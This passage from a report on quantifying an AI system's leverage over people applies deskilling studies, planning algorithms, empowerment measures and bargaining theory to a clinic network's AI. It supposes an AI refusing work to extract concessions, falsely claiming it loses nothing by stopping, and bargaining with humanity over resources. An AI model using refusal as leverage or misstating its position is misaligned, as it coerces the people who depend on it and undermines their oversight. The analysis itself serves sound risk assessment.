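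The decline is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study had no randomized comparison group, so trends over time, seasonal variation or differences between the patients could explain the result. The patients after the change were slightly younger and more often male, though the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for age and sex. The study also cannot separate lost skill from reduced attention on days when the AI was off. Doctors might look harder if they knew the AI was gone for good, so the study may overstate the lasting effect. However, three months is a short time to lose a skill, and years of use might do more harm.

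*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real withdrawal. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

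| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither introducing the AI nor removing it made a significant difference to the experienced group, so these doctors had little to lose. The less experienced group did better with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that this group performed about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, so these doctors lost most of the AI's benefit but kept their original ability.

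For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the change in their odds of finding a growth runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This range excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies count different kinds of growth. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they reached the final phase about 17 months after the first, and ordinary training during that time could have hidden a decline. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

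*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's results reassuring. The evidence as a whole doesn't justify assuming that a year with AI will seriously damage an experienced doctor's skill. An analyst could reasonably use the Polish result as a pessimistic case and the Norwegian one as the main estimate.

### Students after AI tutoring

Unlike doctors, students are still acquiring the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics. Some practiced with GPT Base, a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, whose instructions were designed to protect learning, and some without AI. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with GPT Base did 48% better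 on practice problems than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On an exam taken without the tutors, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this.

If students without AI score 100 on both the practice problems and the exams, students with GPT Base score 148 on the practice problems while using it and 83 on the exams after losing it. The 65-point drop combines a lost benefit of 48 with a learning loss of 17, just as the clinics' loss without a rival combined a lost benefit with lost skill. The total is rough because the practice problems and exams are different tests.

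By the same rough arithmetic, students would lose more, about 127, if GPT Tutor were withdrawn, even though it did almost no harm to their learning. So a system can have great leverage over people even when its developer protects their skills, if it helps them enough.

The experiment covered about 15% of the year's curriculum, and the exam tested students soon after they lost the tutors. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the GPT Base group could catch up. The clinics' staff would be relearning work they once did well, while these students would be learning some of the material for the first time.

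### The price of a month without AI

Researchers can also ask people how much money would make up for the loss. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median in 2026 was about $11, so half of users would give up AI for a month for that much or less.

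This survey comes closest to measuring the withdrawal loss, because a person deciding on a price has to compare a month with AI to a month with whatever they would use instead. The question also rules out switching to another chatbot, which fits a refusal by every AI. The loss would be much smaller if only one product refused. The researchers found that prices did not differ significantly between users of different tools, which suggests that most people could replace one with another.

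The gap between the average and the median means a minority would bear most of the loss. The median price is almost $37 higher for people who use AI regularly than for infrequent users. The average also depends on the highest offer, because 12% of people refused even $500 and the calculation counts them as wanting no more than that. If they each needed $1,000, the average would be about $60 higher.

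The bargain was hypothetical, so people may act differently with real money at stake. Their answers also depend on their guesses about life without AI. If users generally underestimate how long their work would take without it, as Oh and colleagues' participants did, they will ask for too little. Each person also imagined going a month without AI while everyone else still had it. A worker who competes with colleagues might ask for more money as a result, while one who could ask a colleague to run a query might ask for less.

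### From a short interruption to a lasting refusal

Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply their monthly average by twelve and by the number of American users to get a yearly value of $172 billion. They warn that people might want more than twelve times the monthly amount to give up AI for a year. The clinics, by contrast, lose only five times as much from a year-long refusal as from a one-month refusal.

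Both patterns are possible. In a short interruption, people can postpone work, use up stocks and accept lower standards. As the interruption continues, these options run out, which increases the loss per month. But people also have time to find new suppliers, retrain and reorganize, which reduces it.

Suppose the clinics could postpone some of their first month's scans and catch up on 30 points' worth of patients once the system returned. The loss from a one-month refusal would then be 30 points instead of 60. Multiplying that by three would underestimate the loss from a three-month refusal, giving 90 points instead of 150, because the clinics could still catch up on only 30 points. Multiplying it by twelve would overestimate the loss from a year-long refusal, giving 360 points instead of 270, which is the usual 300 less the same 30.

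No study cited in this report followed people through a permanent loss of AI. The Norwegian trial came closest, but it removed one tool from 13 doctors whose hospitals otherwise ran as usual. To estimate the loss from a longer refusal, an analyst has to combine a measured short-term loss with separate estimates of how long a substitute would take to arrive, how much it could do and who else would want it.

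The managers can collect some of this evidence by turning the system off. A week of manual work would be a good check on the estimate of 40 points a month if they chose a busy week and counted postponed patients as untreated. Turning the system off at a single clinic would be safer, but that clinic could borrow staff from the others, which it couldn't do if the system refused everywhere. To check the three-month estimate for installing the rival, they would have to ask its maker how many other customers it could serve at the same time.

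## Computing the loss and its error

Once the managers have estimated what each fallback could do, they still have to find the best combination. In the example, comparing a few plans by hand was enough. A real network could order the rival for only some clinics, hire staff for a few months, or switch plans partway through, and it would need a computer to compare the possibilities.

### Solving the planning problem twice

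Suppose the analyst has a complete model, which lists the states, the actions open to people in each state, and the probabilities and rewards for every combination of their actions and the AI's. Fixing the AI's policy turns this Markov game into a planning problem for one party. For each state and human action, the analyst averages the outcomes over the AI's possible actions under that policy. The analyst solves the problem once for the cooperation policy C and once for the refusal policy R, then subtracts the value to people under R from the value under C.

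The standard method, backward induction, starts with the last month, when there is no future to consider, and works back to the first:

```
best_value(AI_policy):
    V(T+1, s) = 0 for every state s
    for t = T down to 1:
        for every state s:
            for every action a open to people in s:
                Q(a) = expected reward in s, given a and AI_policy
                     + average of V(t+1, s') over the next states s'
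            V(t, s) = the largest Q(a)
    return V(1, starting state)

loss = best_value(C) - best_value(R)
```

For the clinics after a refusal, this gives the following values, in points, as long as the managers have not yet ordered the rival:

| Months left | Work by hand this month, then follow the best plan | Order the rival now | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
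| 3 | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 180 | 180 |
| 5 | 220 | 270 | 270 |
| 12 | 850 | 900 | 900 |

The rival is worth ordering only if at least four months remain. Each entry in the second column is 40 points plus the best value with one month less remaining, so the computer never has to list complete plans.

The work is proportional to the number of months × states × actions per state × next states per action. The clinics have 12 months, four states (rival not ordered, two months from ready, one month from ready, and ready) and at most two actions with one outcome each, so the calculation takes at most 96 steps for each AI policy. Doubling the number of months doubles the work, but adding detail to the states increases it far more. If each clinic could install the rival separately, ten clinics would have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states, which a computer can handle, but twenty would have about 1.1 trillion.

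The analyst needs a separate pass for each combination of goal and AI policy. With 20 goals, one cooperation policy and five refusal policies, that makes 120 passes. The states must record anything else that affects what happens next, such as past behavior that the AI reacts to, or the managers' beliefs about how long the refusal will last. If the AI chooses its policy in response to people's plans, the analyst has to solve for a strategic equilibrium, which is usually much harder.

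### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham also use backward induction for their measure. The probability of attaining a goal is 1 in a state where the person has attained it and 0 in a final state where they have not. In any other state, it is the average probability over the next states, slightly reduced for delay. A model of human behavior supplies the person's actions, so the analyst doesn't have to find the best ones. But each goal needs a separate pass, so a model with 1,000 states needs 1,000 passes if every state counts as a possible goal.

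They give a formula that avoids this:

2^Pow(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^Pow(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, Pr(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ if the person tries to, γ (gamma) is the reduction for one step of delay, and ζ is the exponent that rewards reliability. One pass is enough for all goals. If different paths can lead to the same state, the formula counts each path as a separate goal.

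The shortcut can change the result. In the booking example, if we ignore delay and use an exponent of 2, the patient has log₂(1 + 4) = 2.32 bits with the system and log₂(1 + 4 × ¼) = 1 bit without it. She loses 1.32 bits instead of the 2 bits found earlier, because the 1 in the formula counts her present state as a goal she has already reached. An analyst should therefore use the same version of the formula for every figure in a comparison.

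Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a two-phase learning method for models too large for backward induction. The first phase learns how people would pursue each goal if they expected the AI to take the worst action it had not ruled out. The second learns the AI's policy and people's chances of success together. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure about the second, because the AI's policy and people's chances depend on each other. They tested the method in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside.

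Measuring a withdrawal loss should be easier than training such a robot, because the analyst fixes the AI's policy in advance. The success probabilities then have a single solution, and the difficulty with the second phase disappears. In August 2026, the same researchers announced another paper on estimating their measures in large models, but it does not appear to have been published by early December.

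### Empowerment and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Empowerment is harder to compute because its usual definition treats a whole sequence of actions as one choice. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes it exactly by listing every sequence for each state, so each extra step multiplies the length of the list by the number of actions. With four actions and ten steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences.

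The list of sequences is unnecessary if nothing happens by chance. As *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who takes ten steps on an open grid, each in one of four directions, can finish on 121 squares, so empowerment is log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. A computer can find those squares by extending the set of reachable squares one step at a time, which means checking 1,540 moves instead of about a million sequences.

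When chance matters, the usual tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the way of choosing actions that makes the results most informative. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how likely each result is, given the current probabilities of the actions.
2. Measure how much each action's results differ from that overall pattern, in bits, and multiply the action's probability by 2 to that power.
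3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a patient can ask for nine o'clock, ask for ten o'clock, or say that either will do, in which case the staff toss a coin. The algorithm starts by giving each request a probability of one third, which produces an estimate of 0.67 bits. Nine and ten o'clock are then equally likely results. Asking for a particular time makes the result certain, which differs from these even odds by 1 bit, while saying "either" leaves the odds even. The algorithm therefore doubles the probability of each specific request, leaves that of "either" unchanged, and rescales all three to sum to 1. The new probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give 0.8 bits. The next two rounds give 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and the estimate approaches the true capacity of 1 bit as the probability of "either" approaches zero.

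*Empowerment* suggests stopping the algorithm after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimate barely changes, but an estimate can change slowly while it is still far from the answer. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, describe a safer rule, which is to stop when no action's probability grows by more than a chosen proportion in one round. This guarantees a limit on the remaining error. In small models the error can be negligible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50,000 random states with eight actions and five outcomes, and the first 150 results matched those from a second program to about a ten-billionth of a bit.

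A million sequences is also feasible. Pinto and Ribeiro study a communication channel that randomly loses some of the bits sent through it. Earlier researchers had run the algorithm on 2¹⁷ and then 2²⁸ possible inputs. By running many calculations in parallel on graphics processors, Pinto and Ribeiro reached 2³¹, about 2 billion, in some cases. The regular structure of their channel lets them recalculate probabilities as needed instead of storing them all, which may not be possible for a model of a clinic. Four actions over 20 steps also give 1.1 trillion sequences, far more than 2³¹, and the analyst has to repeat the calculation for every state of interest.

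Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment in which the person sees what happens after each action and can respond. This suits people coping with a refusal better than a version in which the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. The measure also splits into one term for each step, so an analyst can compute it by backward induction, with a small Blahut–Arimoto calculation in each state. But it counts two routes to the same square as different results, so the person on the open grid would have 20 bits instead of 6.9.

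### Approximate and learned estimates

Researchers have long looked for methods that need less computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes several, including random sampling and a method that keeps only the most useful short action sequences and builds longer ones from them. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) proposes a replacement for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm because Blahut–Arimoto was too slow for a robot to use while moving.

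Variational methods train a model to guess the action from the result. Better guesses mean the result must contain more information about the action, so how well the model guesses sets a lower limit on the mutual information. When clinic staff take bookings by telephone, for example, a model that gives a probability of ½ to the request matching the patient's appointment and ⅙ to each of the others recovers the full 0.21 bits. An overconfident model that gives 0.7 to the matching request and 0.1 to each of the others recovers only 0.08 bits.

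A lower limit on each term does not give a lower limit on the difference. If the estimate for the working booking system is the correct 2 bits, the overconfident model makes the loss look like 1.92 bits instead of 1.79. This error is likely because the analyst will usually have much more data from when the AI system worked.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a contrastive method, which trains neural networks to distinguish states that followed an action from states taken from other points in the data. One network receives the person's action as input and another does not, and the difference between their scores shows how much the action mattered. This difference can be off by an unknown constant. The constant doesn't matter when training an assistant, because adding it to every option leaves the best one unchanged. But an analyst who trains separate networks for cooperation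 and refusal may get two different constants. If one estimate is 0.3 bits too high and the other 0.2 bits too low, the loss is off by 0.5 bits. The analyst could check for this with a situation in which the person has no influence, where both estimates should be zero.

The paper's experiments show that the estimate works as a training signal. In one layout of a cooking game, an assistant trained with it scored 91, while one that acted at random scored 69. A third, trained to increase the variety of final states as a substitute for empowerment, scored 5. These scores do not measure the estimate's accuracy in bits, and the people in the experiments were simulated.

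Song and colleagues adapted the contrastive method to conversations between language model agents and their surroundings. They used a pretrained model to turn text into numbers that the networks can compare. A similar method might use people's messages to estimate what they can do, but it would need messages written while the AI was refusing to cooperate.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that needs only two figures from a system's records: the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, P, and the average number of goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not, K. With N possible goals, their formula is

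P log₂(P ÷ K/N) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) ÷ (1 − K/N))

This is a lower limit on how much an observer could learn about people's goals from what happens to them. For the patient with four possible times, the limit falls from 2 bits to 0.21 when the staff take over. But it would be 0.42 bits if the staff never gave her the time she asked for, because her appointment would still rule out one of the four requests. The fall in P from 1 to 0.5 is a more informative measure of a withdrawal loss. Both measures require someone to record which time she wanted, and records from a working system don't measure what would happen after a refusal.

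### Refusals by several systems

If the clinics relied on 20 AI systems, any combination of them might refuse. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, including the one in which none refuses, and each needs its own best plan. At one second per plan, finding them all would take about 12 days.

As long as people can ignore a working system, one more refusal can never leave them better off, so the loss is greatest when all 20 systems refuse, and the analyst doesn't need to search for the worst case. The small groups that matter are harder to find. Suppose two systems take bookings and each can do the other's work. The clinics lose nothing if only one refuses, but 20 points a month if both do. Testing the systems one at a time would miss this. There are only 1,350 ways for one, two or three systems to refuse, so the analyst can check them all exactly.

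For larger groups, the analyst can draw combinations at random and average the losses. If the losses have a standard deviation of 200 points, 1,000 random combinations give an average with a standard error of about 6. The choice of probabilities matters more than the number of draws. Tossing a coin for each system produces groups of about ten with nothing in common, but real refusals are more likely to involve systems built on the same model, so the analyst should draw groups in proportion to how likely they are to refuse together. Even then, 1,000 draws will probably miss a disastrous combination with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, so an average loss can't replace the direct check of small groups.

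### Errors in a difference

A loss is less certain than the two values it comes from. Suppose the estimate of 1,200 points with the AI system has a standard error of 60, and the estimate of 900 without it has a standard error of 45. Each is 5% of its estimate. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the loss is

√(60² + 45²) = 75

The standard error is 25% of the 300-point loss. Going about two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 150 to 450 points. A range calculated this way should include the true figure about 95% of the time.

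The two errors are often related. If more patients need treatment than the analyst expected, for example, both estimates may be too low. The analyst can use this to reduce the error in the loss by simulating the two worlds in pairs, with the same patients arriving on the same days and the same staff off sick. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the loss falls to √(60² + 45² − 2 × 0.8 × 60 × 45), or about 36 points, and the range narrows to about 230 to 370.

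Pairing doesn't always help. In a bad flu season, the AI system might treat more patients than usual while staff working by hand fell further behind. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error would rise to 91. Nor does pairing reduce errors in figures that matter only after a refusal. Suppose the uncertainty in the 900 points comes from these three figures:

| Estimate | Standard error | Effect on the loss |
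|---|---|---|
| Manual work, 40 points a month | 5 points | 3 months × 5 = 15 points |
| The rival's work, 90 points a month | 3.3 points | 9 months × 3.3 = 30 points |
| Installation time, 3 months | 0.6 months | 50 points × 0.6 = 30 points |

If the three errors are independent, they combine to give the standard error of 45. A firm installation date from the rival's maker would reduce it, but running more simulations would not, because the uncertainty is in the input figures.

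A standard error also poorly describes a possibility that would change the whole plan. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival would refuse too, the managers face a loss of either 300 or 750 points. They need to see both figures because the average, 390, is not a possible outcome.

### Errors in the search

Even with a perfect model, a planner may not find the best plan. This affects the first term of the formula less, because the managers have had time to learn how to use the AI system well, whereas the second term depends on plans that nobody has tried. A planner that misses good fallbacks therefore overstates both the loss and the AI's leverage.

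The analyst can limit this error by also solving an easier problem, in which people have advantages they would not really have. For example, if the rival were free and ready on the first day, the loss would be the 120 points found earlier. No real plan based on the rival or manual work can do better, so the true loss is at least 120. Waiting three months to order the rival gives an upper limit of 450, so even without finding the best plan, the analyst knows the true loss is between 120 and 450. The lower limit holds only for the alternatives in the model, since an unlisted supplier might be better than the rival.

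A wide search can also make the loss look too small. If the planner compares many plans using uncertain estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick a plan whose value it has overestimated. Suppose two plans are each worth 900 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 45. The higher of the two estimates will average about 925, which understates the loss by about 25. With ten such plans, the loss is understated by about 69 on average. To avoid this, the planner can choose a plan with one set of simulations and estimate its value with a new set.

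The managers should ask a person to list their fallbacks, or at least another AI system that would not refuse at the same time. If they ask the system whose leverage they are measuring, anything it leaves out will make them seem more dependent on it than they are.

### The less familiar world

The model of refusal is usually the weaker of the two, because the clinics' records cover many months with the AI system and perhaps a few days without it. Anyone building a model from these records would have to guess what the staff could do in their third month of manual work. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training a world model could lead to "wishful thinking," particularly about how people behave. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for the plans that seem best, including any that seem good only because the model is wrong.

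Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that their results apply to real people only as far as the model of people's behavior is accurate. They suggest refining such models with data from real interactions and setting a limit on the remaining error. For the clinics, that would mean predicting the result of a trial week without the AI system before the week begins. If the model predicts 10 points and the staff manage 7, the managers should question its other predictions about refusal and widen the range they report.

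### What to report

A reader can't interpret a loss of 300 points without knowing what the analyst assumed. A report on the clinics' system should include at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the clinics |
|---|---|
| What counts | Patients treated, with ten patients to a point |
| Cooperation policy | The present service, 100 points a month |
| Refusal policy | All work stops on the first day without warning and never resumes; no damage to records |
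| Horizon | 12 months, all weighted equally |
| Alternatives considered | Manual work; the rival, ordered at once or later |
| Estimated loss | 300 points, with a range of about 150 to 450 if the errors are independent |
| If the rival refuses too | 720 points if the managers know in advance, 750 if they find out after installing it |

The list of alternatives is the easiest part for an outsider to correct. A radiologist who knows of another supplier can see that the analyst left it out.

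## What a given loss lets the AI obtain

A loss of 300 points sets an upper limit on what the clinics' AI system could obtain by refusing to work. If the managers had to give up more than that to keep the system, they would do better to let it stop and order the rival. Giving up 299 points would leave them with 901 at the end of the year, one more than they would get with the rival. The amount they would concede may be much less than 300, and it depends first on what the AI would lose if they reached no agreement.

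### Costs on both sides

Emerson's equation sets one party's power equal to the other's dependence. Several of his contemporaries preferred to measure power by the changes that A can cause in B's behavior. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, argued that an adequate measure must also include what both parties give up. He used "the costs of A's power" for what A gives up to acquire or use power over B. He used "the strength of A's power" for what B would lose by not complying, because it measures B's incentive to comply.

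The withdrawal loss is a strength in this sense, and at the clinics it is 300. Suppose stopping would also set back the AI system's own goals, meaning the results it reliably acts to bring about, by 100 points. For example, it might reliably act to get more computing time, and lose the use of the clinics' computers if it stopped. To make up for that setback with extra computing time, the managers would have to give up 100 points' worth of care.

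In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin (1978) draws on Harsanyi to argue against describing power as making people act against their will. He points out that few college professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but most would for a million. Power works by changing what people gain or lose from each choice, so predicting whether the managers would give in to their AI system requires knowing what it demands and what kind of refusal it threatens. They might give up 50 points to avoid a one-month refusal that would make them lose 60, but they would not give up 100.

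Harsanyi's first measure suits a situation in which only one side can apply pressure. If the AI system could make a demand that the managers could only accept or reject, it could ask for almost 300 points. But the managers can make demands too, because the system would lose 100 points if they shut it down. For situations like this, Harsanyi developed a different measure based on bargaining theory. *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations*, a companion paper, extends this measure to groups of any size and distinguishes the strength of a person's power from its amount, which is roughly the chance that the group will adopt the policies that person prefers.

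Rausser and Swinnen (2011) note in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that Nash's original theory of bargaining treats what each side gets if bargaining fails as fixed, although the parties can often choose it. The next calculation also treats it as fixed.

### Splitting the gain from agreement

Suppose the managers give up c points and the AI gains the same c points by its own goals. Value is then transferable, which means that one side can hand it to the other without any loss on the way. Compared with a breakdown, an agreement leaves the managers 300 − c points better off and the AI 100 + c points better off. Nash's solution is the value of c that makes the product of these two gains as large as possible:

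(300 − c) × (100 + c)

The two gains always add up to 400, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains 200 points, which makes c = 100. In general,

concession = (people's loss − the AI's loss) / 2

People's net dependence on the AI is the difference between the two losses, here 200. It corresponds to Emerson's power advantage, and the AI obtains half of it.

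Nash chose the product because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Under it, the parties leave no possible gain unused, and they get the same if their positions are identical. Their agreement also stays the same if either side's utility is measured in different units, or if an agreement they would not have chosen is removed.

| Situation | People's loss | The AI's loss | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
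| Rival available in three months | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival on standby | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| No rival | 720 | 100 | 310 |
| AI loses nothing by stopping | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Perfect substitute | 0 | 100 | −50 |

The negative number in the last row means the AI makes the concession, perhaps by doing extra work for the clinics at the expense of its own goals.

As insurance, the standby arrangement was worth giving up 60 points a year only if a long refusal was fairly likely. But it also reduces the concession from 100 points to 10, so the managers come out ahead even if the system never stops. They finish the year with 1,140 − 10 = 1,130 points with the standby and 1,200 − 100 = 1,100 without it.

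The managers could also reduce their net dependence by giving the AI system more to lose by stopping. For example, if the clinics gave it computing time that was worth another 100 points to it and cost them almost nothing, the concession would fall from 100 to 50. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, found pitfalls in Harsanyi's treatment of the costs of power and emphasized how a weaker party influences a stronger one.

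A concession may be worth less to the AI than the clinics lose by making it. If each point the managers give up is worth only half a point to the AI, the product becomes (300 − c) × (100 + c/2), which is largest at c = 50. It now takes 200 points of concession to make up for the AI's loss of 100, and (300 − 200) / 2 also gives 50. If each point is worth only a third of a point to the AI, the concession is zero. An AI therefore has little to gain by bargaining with the clinics if they can do little to advance its goals, however much they depend on it.

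The formula uses only the difference between the losses, so it predicts no concession when the losses are equal, whether each side would lose 10 points or 1,000. *Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article, proposes that the total amount of power in a relationship matters as well as its inequality. Under this proposal, two sides with more total power over each other use more conciliatory tactics and fewer hostile ones, while inequality has the opposite effect. If this is right, making the clinics and their AI system equally dependent on each other would make conflict less likely but any breakdown more damaging.

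### Unequal bargaining power

An equal split is only one possibility. A more general version of Nash's solution gives the AI a bargaining power p between 0 and 1 and maximizes

(300 − c)^(1−p) × (100 + c)^p

The AI then receives a fraction p of the total gain of 400 points, so c = 400p − 100.

| The AI's bargaining power | Rival in three months | Rival on standby | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −45 | 105 |
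| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 310 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 65 | 515 |
| 1 | 300 | 120 | 720 |

The concession equals the withdrawal loss only in the last row, where the AI has all the bargaining power. In the first row, the standby reduces the concession by 45 points, which is less than its fee of 60.

Mohseni uses p for advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action, which do not affect what either side gets if bargaining breaks down. An AI system might have all of these. It could wait through a long dispute without tiring, and it could reconsider its offer many times before a management committee met. But nobody can observe p directly. If the managers conceded 150 points, an analyst could conclude that the AI would lose 100 by stopping and had a bargaining power (p) of 0.625. The same concession would also fit an AI with nothing to lose and the same bargaining power as the managers. To predict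 a concession, the analyst needs evidence about p from outside the deal.

### When the alternative only sets a limit

The equal split treats the 900 points from ordering the rival as the managers' disagreement point. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) criticizes economists for routinely treating outside options this way. Binmore and his colleagues analyze how rational bargainers would behave and conclude that an outside option changes the deal only if someone would otherwise leave and take it.

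The argument depends on the difference between a dispute and a departure. While a dispute continues, each side gets whatever it can manage in the meantime. If one side leaves for good, it gets its outside option. Threatening to leave is useless if the current offer is better than the outside option, because the other side knows that the threat won't be carried out.

At the clinics, staff would work by hand during a dispute. If this lasted all year, the managers would lose 720 points and the AI 100, so under an equal split the managers would concede 310 and keep 890. They would reject this because they could get 900 by ordering the rival. The AI would have to lower its demand to 300, just enough to keep them.

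| What the managers get by leaving | Withdrawal loss | Concession if this is the disagreement point | Concession if it only sets a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 (no rival) | 720 | 310 | 310 |
| 750 (a worse rival) | 450 | 175 | 310 |
| 900 (the usual rival) | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 (the rival in one month) | 200 | 50 | 200 |

On this view, the clinics' loss of 300 would lead to a concession of 300, and a rival worth 750 points would not help the managers at all. But once the rival is good enough to matter, each further point it is worth reduces the concession by a full point instead of half a point.

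A rival on standby is different because the managers could use it during the dispute without giving up on an agreement. That would improve their bargaining position, so the concession would be 10 points on either view. A substitute that people can use temporarily helps them much more in bargaining than one they can only switch to permanently.

Binmore and colleagues tested the two predictions in an experiment, and theirs did well compared with the conventional one. The managers should therefore be cautious about relying on the figure of 100 unless the rival would help them during a dispute.

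### When losses are private

All these calculations assume that each side knows what the other would lose. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, show that bargaining outcomes depend heavily on this assumption. If both sides know everything, then under all the main theories of bargaining, a better fallback never harms a bargainer and may help. This is also standard advice to negotiators.

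The advice can fail when each side's fallback is known only to that side. Van Damme and Lang assume that both sides know some agreement would be better for both than a breakdown. They prove, under mild conditions, that when value is transferable, no procedure that always ends in agreement can give either side better terms, on average, for having a better fallback. The reason is easiest to see when the two fallbacks are unrelated. If claiming a good fallback brought better terms, a side with a bad fallback would claim a good one too.

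The clinics' system could claim that it would lose nothing by stopping. If the managers believed this, an equal split would raise the concession from 100 to 150. But they should expect the system to make this claim whether or not it is true, so they can't learn anything from it. The terms can depend on the true losses only if both sides accept some risk of a breakdown.

The managers may also be at a disadvantage because an AI system with access to the clinics' records could find the contract with the rival's maker, while the managers have no comparable record of what the system would lose. They can at least make sure it knows about the standby, because a fallback it doesn't know about won't improve their terms.

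### Experiments on exchange networks

Sociologists have paid people to trade in small networks to test whether dependence predicts who gains. Suppose three people stand in a line, each neighboring pair can split $2, and the person in the middle can make only one deal. The two at the ends have nobody else to trade with, so if one offers the middle person $1.20, the other can offer $1.30, and so on until the middle person gets almost all of the $2. Theories based on dependence predict this result even though all three people have the same skills and the same money at stake.

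In the larger networks that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, a player's position affected earnings, but by less than such theories predict. The researchers also looked at differences between players apart from their positions. Two people in equally strong positions may get unequal deals, and p represents this kind of difference.

Dependence is therefore a better guide to which side will gain than to how much it will gain. Many players in the experiments may have cared about fairness, and an AI system might not. If an AI followed the theory more closely than people do when bargaining, the experiments would understate what it could obtain.

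These players negotiated terms before they traded, which people and AI systems usually don't do. The clinics' system, for example, does its work and the managers keep it running, without agreeing on terms each month. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports a laboratory experiment that compared negotiated exchange with reciprocal exchange, in which people benefit one another without bargaining over what they will get back. The researchers predicted that people with better alternatives would use their power less in reciprocal exchange. The results supported the reasoning behind this prediction but only some of the specific predictions. The findings suggest that an AI system's leverage might have less effect until somebody starts bargaining over terms.

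*Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, 2016), a review of laboratory experiments in this field, groups them into three approaches. The first focuses mainly on power and network structure, the second on behavior and psychology, including reciprocity, emotions and cohesion, and the third on game theory. A withdrawal loss belongs to the first approach. The second would address whether managers would resent a demand from their software and refuse it even if refusing left them worse off, which could easily matter more than whether the concession is 100 or 150.

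### What people can withhold from an AI

In the equal split, the clinics concede less because the AI would also lose 100 points if it stopped cooperating. If that loss fell to zero, the concession would rise to 150 points, or to 300 if the AI also had all the bargaining power. Mohseni studies what a similar change would mean for humanity as a whole.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. If people's share is too small to sustain what they supply to the AI, the AI keeps only a fraction θ of its productivity. People can also impose a penalty γ on the AI if bargaining fails. This penalty is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

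Suppose the AI does not care about people at all. If it agrees to leave them a share x and stays fully productive, it gets 1 − x of its maximum output. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It will therefore agree only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

Let x_h be the share that would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI. People can be better off than before only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ, where 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on people and γ is the harm people can do to the AI.

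AI may make each unit of resources more useful to people, which lowers x_h. In the form Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. If people can impose no costs, the AI will be willing to leave them that fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its productivity without them. An AI that would keep 90% of its productivity would be willing to leave people less than a tenth of the resources, which is too little. People could make up the difference only if they could impose costs of more than another tenth of its maximum output.

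The AI's capability does not appear in the condition. Doubling its output per unit of resources doubles both what it gets from cooperating and what it gets alone, so the comparison stays the same. But capability can affect the condition indirectly, through γ. If people could destroy 10 units of output, an AI that could produce 50 units would lose a fifth of its output, while one that could produce 1,000 would lose only a hundredth.

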